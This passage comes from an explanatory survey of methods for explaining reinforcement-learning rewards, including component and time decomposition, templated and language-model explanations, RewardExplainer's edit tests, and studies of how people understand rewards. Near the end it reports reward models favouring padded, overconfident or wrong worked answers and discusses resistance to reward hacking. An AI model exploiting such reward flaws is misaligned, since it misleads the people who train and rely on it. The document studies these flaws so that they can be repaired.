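Positive differences are reasons to overtake, and negative ones are reasons not to. The car would gain an expected 28 points of progress even if it stayed behind, so only the other 12 help explain its choice.

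Four differences are easy to read, but some rewards have more than ten components. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, and then just enough disadvantages to show why it needs those advantages. For the car, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Add up the disadvantages: 5 + 3 = 8.
2. Take advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds 8. Progress alone gives 12, so the list of advantages is complete.
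3. Remove the smallest advantage on that list and add up the rest. Progress was the only one, so this leaves 0.
4. Take disadvantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds 0. Energy alone is enough.

The explanation is that the car overtakes because the extra progress outweighs the extra energy. It drops comfort and collisions.

On a wet road, the difference for collisions might be −8 instead of −3. The disadvantages then total 13, so the explanation needs both progress and comfort, which total 14, to outweigh them. Without comfort, the advantages fall to 12, and only energy and collisions together exceed that. The shortened explanation therefore keeps all four components and is no shorter than the full one when the decision is close.

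On the dry road, however, the explanation leaves out the added risk of a collision, which a passenger might most want to know about. If a collision loses 100 points, and we ignore discounting, overtaking raises that risk from 2 to 5 percent. The method omits this because the expected loss of 3 points is less than 5. It selects the components that decide the agent's comparison, which may not be the ones that matter to the listener. A designer could require every explanation to mention collisions, but this would make the message longer.

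The definition also needs a special case for when one action is better in every respect. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both lists are then empty, but their formula requires a sum greater than 0, and an empty list adds up to 0.

### When the reward will arrive

A component difference doesn't tell a passenger whether the 12 points of progress will come in the next few seconds or at the end of the journey. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the Q-value by time instead:

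Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + … + everything after step N

The agent learns each term separately. In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the chest is worth 3.26 and the coins 3.52. Splitting the value by component would separate the chest's value from the coins'. Splitting it by time shows that the coins contribute 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 at successive steps, while the chest contributes all of its 3.26 at the last of those steps. Without discounting, both routes are worth 4, so the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner, and a person who doesn't mind waiting has no reason to share that preference.

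Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to predict their next 40 rewards. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, though training ran about 10 percent slower. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared the predictions for firing immediately and for doing nothing for a step. The predicted reward came sooner with firing, and the predictions after that were the same. Waiting only postponed the reward, which a total of the predicted rewards couldn't have shown.

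These predictions are averages, so an expected reward of 0.5 could mean a guaranteed half point or a 50% chance of one point. Towers and colleagues interpret them as probabilities only when every reward is either zero or the same fixed amount.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the value by component and time together. For the car on the dry road, the differences might look like this:

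| Component | Next 3 seconds | 3 to 10 seconds | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | +1 | +3 | +8 | +12 |
| Comfort | −1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Energy | −4 | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Collisions | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | −7 | +3 | +10 | +6 |

Overtaking lowers the reward at first and raises it later. Knowing this could help a passenger understand why the car has just accelerated into the other lane.

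Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. The method forecast that with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger after 18 to 23 steps. The forecast showed the fuel level at which the taxi's plan changed. The taxi might still refuel when it started with 10 units because it could get stuck in traffic.

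### How the choice of parts changes the explanation

Somebody has to divide the reward into named parts, usually before training starts, as Milani and colleagues note. Any part left unnamed is missing from the chart. The cars that Septon and colleagues trained lost 3 points for crashing, but the charts had bars only for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right, so a viewer could not see the risk of a crash as a separate reason for a car's action.

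Even a complete list can be divided in different ways. Suppose the designer of the overtaking car had split progress into speed and distance covered, worth +6 each. These two terms rise and fall together, and the car would behave as before. But neither term alone outweighs the 8 points of disadvantages, so the explanation needs both. Leaving one out would leave 6, which energy (5) doesn't exceed, so the explanation also has to include collisions. If the designer had kept progress as a single term, the passenger would not have been told about the collision risk.

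*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) addresses this overlap by learning to split the reward so that an agent pursuing one part doesn't collect another. Speed and distance wouldn't meet this condition. The learned parts have no names, though, so a person still has to interpret them.

A language model can do some of the naming. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4.1 the code of a reward function and have it identify the meaningful terms and rewrite the function to return each one separately. A simulation then splits the expected reward by component and by time. For an agent that controls the water levels in connected tanks, the split showed that the agent first corrected the level in one tank and later worked on both. This reward was easy to divide because its formula already consisted of three separate terms. The paper's best accuracy figure,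 97.5 percent, measures how often the system chose the right kind of explanation for a user's question, not how accurately it divided the reward. A program could check that the new terms always add up to the original reward, but this would not reveal a misleading name.

People may also mistake the components for independent controls. If an engineer removes the energy penalty because it seems to be holding the car back, the retrained car might drive faster everywhere, which would increase its expected loss from collisions. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limit of decomposition, since component values describe the current policy, not the one the agent would learn under different weights.

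They also propose measuring how much each component influences a decision by removing it from the total and seeing how much the chosen action changes. Without the progress component, staying behind the lorry would score 6 points more than overtaking, so the car would stay behind. It would still overtake if any one of the other components were removed. This measure guards against reading too much into a component that is large but nearly the same for every action.

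For continuous actions such as steering, the published formula for a component's influence reduces to how steeply that component's own value changes around the current action. This can mislead when the agent has already found the best action. If only two components vary with the steering angle, their slopes at that point must be equal and opposite, so the formula gives them equal influence however much their sizes differ.

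### Right totals made of wrong parts

An agent can choose well even when its component values are wrong, because errors in different components may cancel. If the overtaking car had learned differences of −2 for energy and −6 for collisions, instead of −5 and −3, the total would still be +6 and the car would still overtake. But its minimal explanation would include collisions instead of energy.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found an error of this sort in Lunar Lander, a standard task in which an agent lands a spacecraft. An HRA agent had learned large positive values for components that can only be penalties, an error that would have been hard to spot in a total. They traced it to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

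MacGlashan and colleagues saw the predicted value of the crash penalty drift above zero in the same task. They fixed this by constraining its sign, which made the values easier to interpret without affecting how well the agent learned to land. They also compared each prediction with the reward the agent later received. The prediction for a successful landing did not match that reward near the end of a run, because the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. The prediction improved when the agent's observations included the time since the craft stopped moving.

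Comparing predictions with results works only for actions the agent takes. An explanation of why the agent chose one action over another also depends on its estimates for the action it rejected. Ruggeri and colleagues could check the estimates for both chosen and rejected actions because their taxi task was small enough to calculate the exact answers. The typical error in the predicted probabilities was at most about 2 percentage points, but the largest errors averaged up to 28 points for chosen actions and up to 78 for rejected ones. They conclude that the explanations are reliable. That is fair for most questions, but a user can't tell which explanations are unreliable. They suggest adding confidence intervals in future work.

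### Shaping terms that look like goals

A decomposition shows shaping rewards alongside the real goals. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that in agents that had learned to land safely, the shaping terms for speed and distance from the pad determined almost everything the agents did. The landing bonus and crash penalty hardly mattered, even close to the ground. MacGlashan and colleagues also found that shaping had a large influence, and suggest that the agent may rely on it too much.

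Potential-based shaping changes the value of every route by the same amount, as in the earlier chain of three states, so it should cancel out when one action's value is subtracted from another's. A designer can therefore treat a large difference in a shaping term as a warning that the shaping isn't potential-based and may be changing what the agent prefers, or that the learned values are wrong. Someone who sees only the chart, however, might conclude that the craft's purpose is to fly slowly.

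### Rewards with no ready-made parts

A reward function written as code usually has terms people can name. A neural network that learns a reward from human choices produces a single score, and its internal parts don't correspond to anything a person wrote.

*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fits a readable formula, a linear or quadratic function of named features, to an agent's estimated values in a taxi task. The weights point to subgoals such as having the passenger on board. But the formula describes values, not rewards, so a feature can have a large weight merely because it leads to reward later.

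*IR³* (2026) splits the reward by breaking down the reward network's internal activity. The network's last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of this activity, so writing the activity as a sum of parts also splits the reward into parts. To find the parts, the method trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each pattern of activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The result is a list of how much each active feature raises or lowers the reward. People still have to work out what each feature represents, and the listed amounts add up to the original reward only as accurately as the autoencoder reproduces the activity.

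An exact split can also mislead. *reward-lens* divides a language reward model's score exactly among the layers of its network. But when activity from a worse answer replaced a part's own activity, the score did not reliably change most for the parts with the largest contributions. Ranking the parts by contribution and by this change gave an average correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other (1 would be perfect agreement). For one pair of answers, the final layer's feed-forward part contributed the most (5.60 points), but replacing its activity had almost no effect, while replacing the activity of the first layer's feed-forward part changed the score by 30.31.

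These figures come from only three pairs of answers per model. The paper's explanation is that other parts of the network compensate for a late change, while the whole network depends on the early layers. This can't fully explain the result for the final layer, because there is no later layer to compensate.

Developers can also build the parts in from the start. One of the two models, ArmoRM, scores each answer on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. This restores something like the components of a handwritten reward, but an objective that decides the score for one prompt may barely affect the score for another.

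## Turning reward numbers into sentences

An engineer can work from a chart of component values, but a passenger or a factory operator usually wants a sentence. A fluent sentence can still misstate those values. A sentence is faithful if it agrees with the values or behaviour it is meant to explain, even if the values themselves are incorrect.

### Five steps for a blue cube

In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (2023), Lu, Zhao and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up cubes and leave bowls alone, taking purple cubes first and red ones last. Two networks, one for colour and one for shape, each give every pixel of an overhead image a Q-value, and the arm picks at the pixel with the highest total. In one scene, the researchers compared the selected pixel with the pixels that scored highest for colour alone and for shape alone.

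| Pixel | Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A | blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B | red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Turning this table into a sentence takes five steps:

1. Choose which numbers matter. A designer can use the values of the selected action or, as in the minimal explanations described earlier, its differences from another action.
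2. Pick the contrast. Compared with A, the selected pixel is 0.020 worse on colour and 0.090 better on shape. Compared with B, it is 0.540 better on colour and 0.229 worse on shape. The reason for the choice therefore depends on which alternative the listener has in mind.
3. Turn sizes into words. The selected total is 7 percent higher than A's and 41 percent higher than B's, so "slightly better" and "much better" might suit. The designer needs a rule for where one ends and the other begins, and percentages won't work in a task where totals can be negative.
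4. Name the component in the listener's terms. "Colour" here means a place in an order that runs from purple to red, which a visitor couldn't guess.
5. Check the sentence against the numbers.

If a visitor asks about B, the explanation might be that the robot takes cubes in rainbow order, starting with purple, so it picks blue before red. The explanation leaves out shape, even though B scores higher on it. This helps the visitor, because both objects are cubes and mentioning a better shape would be confusing.

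Picking up a cube earns a shape reward of 1, and no reward in this task is negative, so a pick that is sure to succeed should have a shape value of at least 1. An engineer would want to know that the three learned shape values are all well below 1, because either they reflect a chance that the pick will fail or they are wrong.

### The same values in a template and in a prompt

Lu and colleagues wrote one template for the question "why this action?" and another for "why this action and not that one?". The first template names whichever of the two components has the higher value at the selected pixel, which here is colour. But colour can't be why the robot preferred this pixel to A, the runner-up, because A scores higher on colour.

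The contrastive template compares the two pixels and gives shape as the reason, which agrees with the signs of the differences. But both pixels lie on blue cubes, perhaps the same one, so the listener would hear that the robot preferred one blue cube to another because of its shape. The difference of 0.090 may reflect how well the suction cup would grip at each point, or it may be noise in the estimates, but a template inserts the component's name in either case.

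The researchers also gave ChatGPT a description of the task, the values in the table and the differences between pixels, so that people could ask questions in their own words. When someone asked why the robot had not chosen B, ChatGPT correctly replied that the selected pixel had a better colour value, which outweighed B's better shape value. Its answer to the simple question was true but unhelpful, since it said only that the pixel had the highest total, based on its shape and colour.

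A language model can also go wrong because of errors in its prompt. The printed prompt gives the shape difference between the selected pixel and A as −0.09 instead of +0.09, and the difference from B as −0.279 instead of −0.229. These errors may be only in the paper and not in the prompt the researchers used. But under the printed figures, the selected pixel is worse than A on both components and yet better overall. A model asked about A might point out the contradiction, or it might give a plausible but false reason, such as a better colour.

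A program could catch both errors before the model writes anything by checking that the component differences add up to the difference between the totals. For A, the printed differences add up to −0.11, but the totals differ by +0.07. After the model answers, a program could also check each comparison in the text against the table.

Lu and colleagues do neither. They consider their explanations somewhat reliable because the robot does its task well, grasping successfully about 91 percent of the time. This is evidence that the totals are right, but an agent can reach the right total from wrong parts, as happened in Lunar Lander.

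### Sentences that add up to a proof

A program can choose which numbers to show so that they prove the recommended action is best. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, did this for a system that advises students on which courses to take. They write an action's value as a sum over outcomes, multiplying each outcome's reward by the number of times the student can expect to reach it. Their program adds up these products, largest first, until the sum exceeds the value of every other action. It counts each omitted outcome at the lowest possible reward, so the omissions can't overturn the result.

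Suppose a student needs six electives and courses in three subject areas, and the lowest reward for each requirement is zero.

| Outcome | Reward | Expected times, recommended courses | Expected times, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes six electives | 100 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Covers three areas | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total value | | 131 | 105 |

Completing the electives contributes 86 points. This is less than 105, so the program adds the 45 points for covering the areas, and the explanation has to include both outcomes.

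If the recommended action reaches an outcome at least twice as often as any other action, the program then writes that its frequency is higher than any other's. If the action leads by less or ties, the program writes "as high as any other action". Both outcomes in the example get this second wording, so a student could not tell that the electives are the whole reason for the recommendation, or that the two options are equally good for covering the areas.

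The rule works especially badly for an event that can happen only once. If the best alternative gives a student a 51 percent chance of graduating and the recommended courses make graduation certain, the sentence still makes the two options sound equal, because 100 is less than twice 51.

The numbers can mislead too. In one of the paper's examples, a student will complete the electives "about 0.86 times", which means a probability of 86 percent. Khan and colleagues also explained a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. A caregiver would read that doing nothing now is likely to lead to the state "NoPrompt" about 12.71 times. This count is discounted, so with a discount factor of 0.95 over 100 steps, even a run with no prompts would give 19.9 rather than 100. The researchers accept that users may need to be told about the discounting.

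The explanations were usually short. The program needed one sentence in 134 of 182 course-planning situations and two in the rest. For handwashing, explanations never needed more than 6 of the 19 possible sentences, and they were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

Khan and colleagues showed explanations to 37 computer science students. The students said they understood 59 percent of the generated ones without further information. In 9 of the 26 cases where they had disagreed with a recommendation, the explanation changed their minds. About two thirds found human advisers' explanations easier to understand.

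Many students wanted to know why the system ranked its choice above theirs. The researchers therefore extended the program to fill in the same templates for the student's preferred courses. In the example above, the student would see 0.86 beside 0.60 for the electives and 0.90 beside 0.90 for the areas.

### A robot that checks only the sign

Other templates keep only the sign of the number. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes a robot that scans buildings for danger before a human teammate searches them. The robot can put each part of its decision process into words, including its confidence, its sensor readings and its reward. For each goal, a designer writes one sentence for a positive expected reward and another for a negative one. The robot calculates the expected reward for keeping its teammate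 alive and for finishing quickly, then picks the matching sentences.

One of these warns the teammate that protective gear "will slow you down a little". The designer chose the words "a little", so they would stay the same even if the gear took half an hour to put on instead of 30 seconds.

Taken literally, the rule would also make the robot warn of a delay every time, because time always reduces reward in this task and the expected reward for speed is therefore negative whatever the robot recommends. The robot should instead use the sign of a difference in expected reward, such as that between wearing the gear and going without it.

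In a companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill review evidence on whether to express uncertainty in words or numbers. People prefer to receive numbers because numbers are accurate, but they use words when they tell somebody else a probability. In one study of medical decisions, people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words. A robot could give both, for example "This building is probably safe (67 percent)".

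In their experiments, explanations improved trust and team performance, but these explanations described confidence and sensor readings, not reward. A faithful explanation can also still mislead. One simulated robot with a faulty camera reports that it has not detected any gunmen. This is an accurate description of what the robot observed, but its teammate may still walk into danger.

### Letting a language model choose the tool

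Templates answer only the questions their designer expected. TalkToAgent, which Kim and colleagues demonstrated on connected water tanks, accepts questions in ordinary language and divides the work among five language model agents:

1. A coordinator reads the question and picks a tool. One tool measures which inputs influenced an action, another forecasts future rewards, and three others simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.
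2. If the tool needs new code, a coder writes it. To forecast rewards by component, for example, the coder splits the reward function into named terms, as described earlier.
3. If the code fails to run, a debugger suggests a correction and the coder tries again.
4. An evaluator checks whether code that runs does what the user asked for.
5. An explainer receives the resulting charts, a description of how to read them and a description of the tanks, and writes a short answer.

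The 97.5 percent accuracy mentioned earlier is the coordinator's, measured over ten runs of a 90-question test using GPT-4.1 with a few examples in its prompt. Without the examples, accuracy was 96.6 percent. The smallest model tested scored 88.7 percent with examples and 85.0 percent without. Most mistakes involved ambiguous requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. GPT-4.1 also passed the right settings to the tool every time.

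To measure failures, they asked for ten new control rules, such as a simple on-off controller, and allowed the system up to ten attempts at each. They ran this test seven times. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same error until it ran out of attempts. The debugger substantially reduced both attempts and failures, and the system recovered even after writing a rule that did not match the request.

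None of these figures measures the final sentences. The evaluator checks code, and its instructions cover only new control rules, not the split reward or the explainer's answer. Kim and colleagues judged the answers themselves, and their published examples contain errors that can't show up in a figure for tool choice.

In one example, a user asks whether doing the opposite would stop the water in the first tank from initially moving the wrong way. The researchers interpreted the simulation as showing that this problem eased immediately but got worse in the second tank, so control suffered overall. According to an answer printed in their supplement, however, opposite control amplifies the effect and makes both immediate and long-term control worse. The overall conclusion is the same, but the answer is inconsistent with the immediate improvement the researchers described, which is what the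 user had asked about.

Another answer explains which tank most influenced each pump. According to the supplement, its numbers and wording differ slightly from the main paper's because the researchers corrected an error in the code that calculates influence. Before the correction, the language model had written a fluent explanation of the uncorrected numbers, and nothing in the wording would have alerted a reader to the error.

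The name of a reward term can mislead even when the numbers are right. The tank reward has a small penalty equal to the squared change in the pump settings from one step to the next. Kim and colleagues call it a penalty on control effort, and the same term appears in the explainer's output, where the agent "sacrifices some control effort in the short term". An operator could easily think this means the pumps are using more electricity. But a pump running steadily at full power incurs no penalty, so "avoiding sudden changes" would be a better name.

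### One match for explaining and rewarding

A program can learn which sentences fit which situations instead of calculating a sentence from the agent's values. In *State2Explanation* (2023), Das, Chernova and Kim use such a program both to explain an agent to people and to give the agent extra rewards during training.

Experts first list concepts that matter for the goal, such as blocking an opponent's win in the game Connect 4, and write a sentence for each combination. There are nine sentences for Connect 4 and thirteen for Lunar Lander. Two networks then learn to turn moves and sentences into points in the same space. For each training pair, they reduce

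(distance between move and sentence − y)²

where y is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs therefore end up close together and mismatched pairs about one unit apart. To explain a new move, the program finds the nearest sentence.

The same sentence determines the extra reward. In Connect 4, a move earns 1 point if the sentence mentions taking the centre or making an open three-in-a-row, 5 if it mentions blocking a win, and 10 if it mentions winning. These numbers come from trial and error and are not potential-based. An agent that blocks two threats before winning collects at least 20 points, while one that wins immediately collects 10, so the rewards could in principle encourage an agent to prolong the game.

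The agent learned despite this. The program retrieved the wrong sentence for 13.9 percent of moves during training, but the agent still needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than one without the extra rewards to reach a similar share of wins. (One figure caption gives the saving as 200 steps, probably because it counts in thousands.) In Lunar Lander, the program retrieved almost every sentence correctly, and the agent learned about as well as one with the standard expert-written reward.

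These results don't yet show that the learned match is necessary. Das and colleagues labelled their training data with exact rules, such as whether a token blocks three in a row, and those rules could have supplied the rewards directly. The method would be more useful for concepts that only people can recognise, with labels perhaps taken from recorded commentary, but that remains future work.

To test the sentences, the researchers had novices play three scored games, watch an expert agent with or without explanations, and then play three more. In the Connect 4 study of 75 participants, those who read the retrieved sentences improved more than those who received no information, only the recommended action, or the action with its numerical values. The numerical values gave no advantage, which supports turning them into words.

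In a Lunar Lander study with 105 participants, the original sentences did not help. All but one of the thirteen mention position, speed and tilt, so firing an engine and doing nothing had nearly the same explanation. The researchers then filtered out concepts that were not urgent. For example, they mentioned position only when the craft was more than 0.15 units off centre. They also merged repeated advice into sentences such as "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". Only participants who received sentences with both changes improved significantly more than those who received no sentences.

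The scoring may make the Connect 4 result look somewhat better than it is. People were scored by their average reward per move, with the same points used to train the agent. So those who had just read that three in a row is good earned points for making three in a row, whether or not they won.

The sentences also describe the move, not the agent's reasons for it. If two agents make the same move in the same position, one to win and the other because it always plays column 4, the program gives both the same explanation. Using the match to train the agent reduces this problem, because the agent has at least received rewards for the concepts in its explanations. But the program never uses the agent's Q-values, so its 88 percent retrieval accuracy in Connect 4 measures how well the sentences fit the board.

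### Editing an answer to test a sentence

Most reward models for language models have no named components that a sentence could report. *RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026, proposes explanations in words and tests them by editing the answers.

A small language model reads a request and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher. It writes up to three "mechanisms", the paper's term for short descriptions of behaviour that could explain the difference in score. For each mechanism, a second language model marks the relevant phrases, adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer, and removes it from the higher-scored one. Adding the behaviour should raise an answer's score, and removing it should lower the score. Both edits should change as little else as possible.

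In one example, the request is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed mechanism is that the better answer responds directly before giving context. The editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scored answer, and its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. In the higher-scored answer, the editor moved the same information from the first sentence to the end of the second, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

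The second edit is the better test because it mainly changes the order. The lower-scored answer confusingly stated that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly", so the first edit also added a clear correction. The reward model may have responded to that correction instead of the position.

These test results also serve as training data. The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. It then trains on pairs of its own descriptions, learning to prefer those that passed both tests over those that did not. The table gives the results for one reward model, using 300 new pairs of answers and three descriptions for each pair. In the last column, another language model saw only a description and the two answers, and had to identify which answer the reward model preferred.

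| Source of the descriptions | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered it | Passed both | Preference predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of qualities | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer before feedback | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| RewardExplainer after feedback | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Feedback from the reward model helped. An explainer with only 4 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o, which had written the explainer's first training examples. Explainers for the other two reward models also improved, and the best versions passed both tests 41 and 45 percent of the time. More than half of the descriptions still failed at least one test. GPT-4o's descriptions failed nearly two thirds of the time, which shows the risk of asking a language model to explain a score without checking its answer.

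The test is also easy to pass, because any change in the right direction counts. In an example about ocean waves, the proposed mechanism was that the better answer invites the user to clarify the question. Removing that invitation lowered the score by 0.31, out of a gap of 8.78 points between the two answers. This edit passes just as the cattle edit does, although the cattle edit closed 40 percent of the gap. A designer could require a minimum change, or report what share of the gap each edit closes.

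A description can also pass because the reward model gives that behaviour a high reward everywhere, even if the behaviour had little to do with the original difference between the two answers. Training on the test may encourage this, since it rewards the explainer for proposing edits that usually work. The prediction score partly guards against this, because the judge can't use a description that fits both answers equally well to tell them apart.

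The tests can expose bad reasons for a score as well as good ones. One request was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The higher-scored answer showed several steps and ended with v = 24, while the lower-scored one gave only 4. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.59. The faithful explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to worked solutions even when they are wrong.

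Developers can use such findings to repair the learned reward. The researchers looked for mechanisms that had passed both tests in cases where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. For one model they found six, including padding, polished language and excessive confidence. They took answers that people had rejected, had GPT-4o add one of these features, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. To control for the extra training, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

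| Test | Original reward model | After ordinary extra training | After targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to reward hacking | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Resistance to judging biases | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| General judgement | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

Ordinary training accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement on the first test but only about 20 percent on the second. The repair therefore helped most with the biases, and it slightly worsened general judgement. It is less clear whether the repair depended on the descriptions being faithful, because the researchers did not train a third copy against equally plausible biases that had failed the editing test.

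## How well people understand an explained reward

A sentence can describe a reward accurately and still leave the reader with the wrong idea of it. The only way to find out whether readers understand the reward is to test them, because people's reports of how well they understood are unreliable.

### Four tests

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of how well someone knows an agent's reward. All four tests can be used in the grid with +10 in the left corner and +100 in the right.

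| Test | What the person does | A good answer in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes the reward in their own words | "A small prize on the left, a big one on the right" |
| Features and weights | Picks the features that count and says how much | Ranks the right corner above the left |
| Preference | Picks the better of two trajectories | Picks the walk to the right |
| Best demonstration | Shows the best behaviour | Walks to the right |

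Free response and feature choice test what people know about the reward itself, while preference and demonstration test whether they know what behaviour it leads to. People can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the right corner is worth 50 will still demonstrate the perfect route, and someone who knows both numbers can still predict the wrong route if they are mistaken about the discount factor.

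The two kinds of knowledge were also distinct in experiments. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, validated four measures on people using factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together. The measures formed two groups, one for knowledge of features and weights and one for knowledge of behaviour.

The feature ranking score compares two sets of pairwise statements, such as "deliveries matter more than steps":

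FR = (statements in both sets) / (statements in either set)

The warehouse robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 20 for crossing the busy aisle, 8 for crossing its quiet end and 1 for each step. Ranking these four features by size gives six statements about which of two features matters more. A person who thinks the quiet end matters more than the busy aisle gets five right and adds a wrong one. The person's set and the correct set share five statements and contain seven between them, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. Each mistake counts twice, once as a missing statement and once as a wrong one. A person who ranked the features at random would average about 0.37.

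The best demonstration score compares the person's route with the best and worst possible routes, using the true reward R:

BD = 1 − [R(best) − R(person's)] / [R(best) − R(worst)]

The robot's best route is worth 86. If the worst route is worth 46, a person who demonstrates the direct route, worth 70, scores 1 − 16/40 = 0.6. If the warehouse also had a route worth only 6, the same mistake would score 0.8. The scores are therefore useful for comparing explanations within one task, but not for comparing tasks.

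### Stating the reward or leaving people to infer it

Explanations divide in the same way as the tests. Some give people the reward's features and weights, and others show the agent's behaviour and leave people to infer the reward, which is the task of inverse reinforcement learning.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanations for rewards with few and many features. As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Stating the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, but workload was also higher when people were given all or nearly all of it.

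Abstractions supported understanding better than any approach except direct information. An abstraction groups related features under one heading, so separate penalties for hitting shelves, pallets and carts might become "avoid obstacles". For complex rewards, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings.

In later experiments, Sanneman varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents they dealt with. The trade-off between complete information and workload remained, and the results showed that an abstraction has to suit the task and the user. For example, the abstraction "avoid obstacles" would not help someone who needs to know whether the robot's reward penalizes hitting a shelf more than hitting a cart. People gave better ratings to settings with more agents. Sanneman suggests that many agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret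 than a few with complicated ones.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

A designer usually has to choose the groups in an abstraction by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to generate them automatically and predict how well they would work. Their method sorts the features X into groups Z, from which a listener has to predict the reward Y. It chooses the groups that maximise

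I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. I(Y; Z) measures how informative the explanation is about the reward, and I(X; Z) measures its complexity, meaning how much detail about the features it keeps. A larger β produces coarser groups.

The researchers judged the resulting groups by distortion, which is the average squared error when a listener uses the groups to make the best possible prediction of each reward. For example, four equally likely cells might be worth 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

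| Groups | Complexity in bits | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell separate | 2 | 0 |
| 0 with 0.2, and 0.8 with 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 with 0.8, and 0.2 with 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| All four together | 0 | 0.17 |

Pairing similar cells halves the complexity with almost no loss, while pairing dissimilar cells is nearly as bad as giving no explanation. But the formula above gives both pairings the same score, because mutual information doesn't depend on how close the four rewards are in value. Each pairing reveals exactly one bit about them. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that informativeness doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, which is why they measure distortion. They also write that the method will group features with similar rewards, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee this when every reward is different.

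The researchers ran two online experiments and analysed the answers of 45 people in each. In one, people had to cross a 5-by-5 grid and collect as much reward as possible. In the other, they collected coloured samples whose reward depended on how much blue the colour contained. Heat maps divided the cells or colours into one to eight regions. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the researchers included bad maps, such as vertical strips unrelated to the reward.

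The table gives rank correlations, where 1 or −1 would mean a perfectly consistent relationship.

| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, changing smoothly | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, changing smoothly | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, changing in jumps | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

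All entries without a p-value or comment were significant at p < 0.001. The link between workload and complexity became significant in both experiments when the researchers combined the two rewards and allowed for differences between people.

For the grids, the fitted line was

workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity

A designer could use this line to set a limit. If the workload score had to stay below 135, three regions of equal size would be acceptable (133) but four would not (147). The designer would then choose the three regions with the least distortion. But the line describes an average, and some people will find three regions harder than others find eight.

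In the colour experiment, the line started at 156, so even the simplest explanation came with about twice the workload of its counterpart in the grid. The difference is as large as the effect of adding 2.3 bits of detail to a grid map. Different people took part, and the colour task may be harder. But the grid's heat map lay on the same squares that people had to cross, while the colour map was separate and people had to carry the information over. Sanneman and colleagues think this separation also helps explain why better colour maps didn't reliably lead to better demonstrations. Another reason is that some people found the best path by luck, even with an uninformative map.

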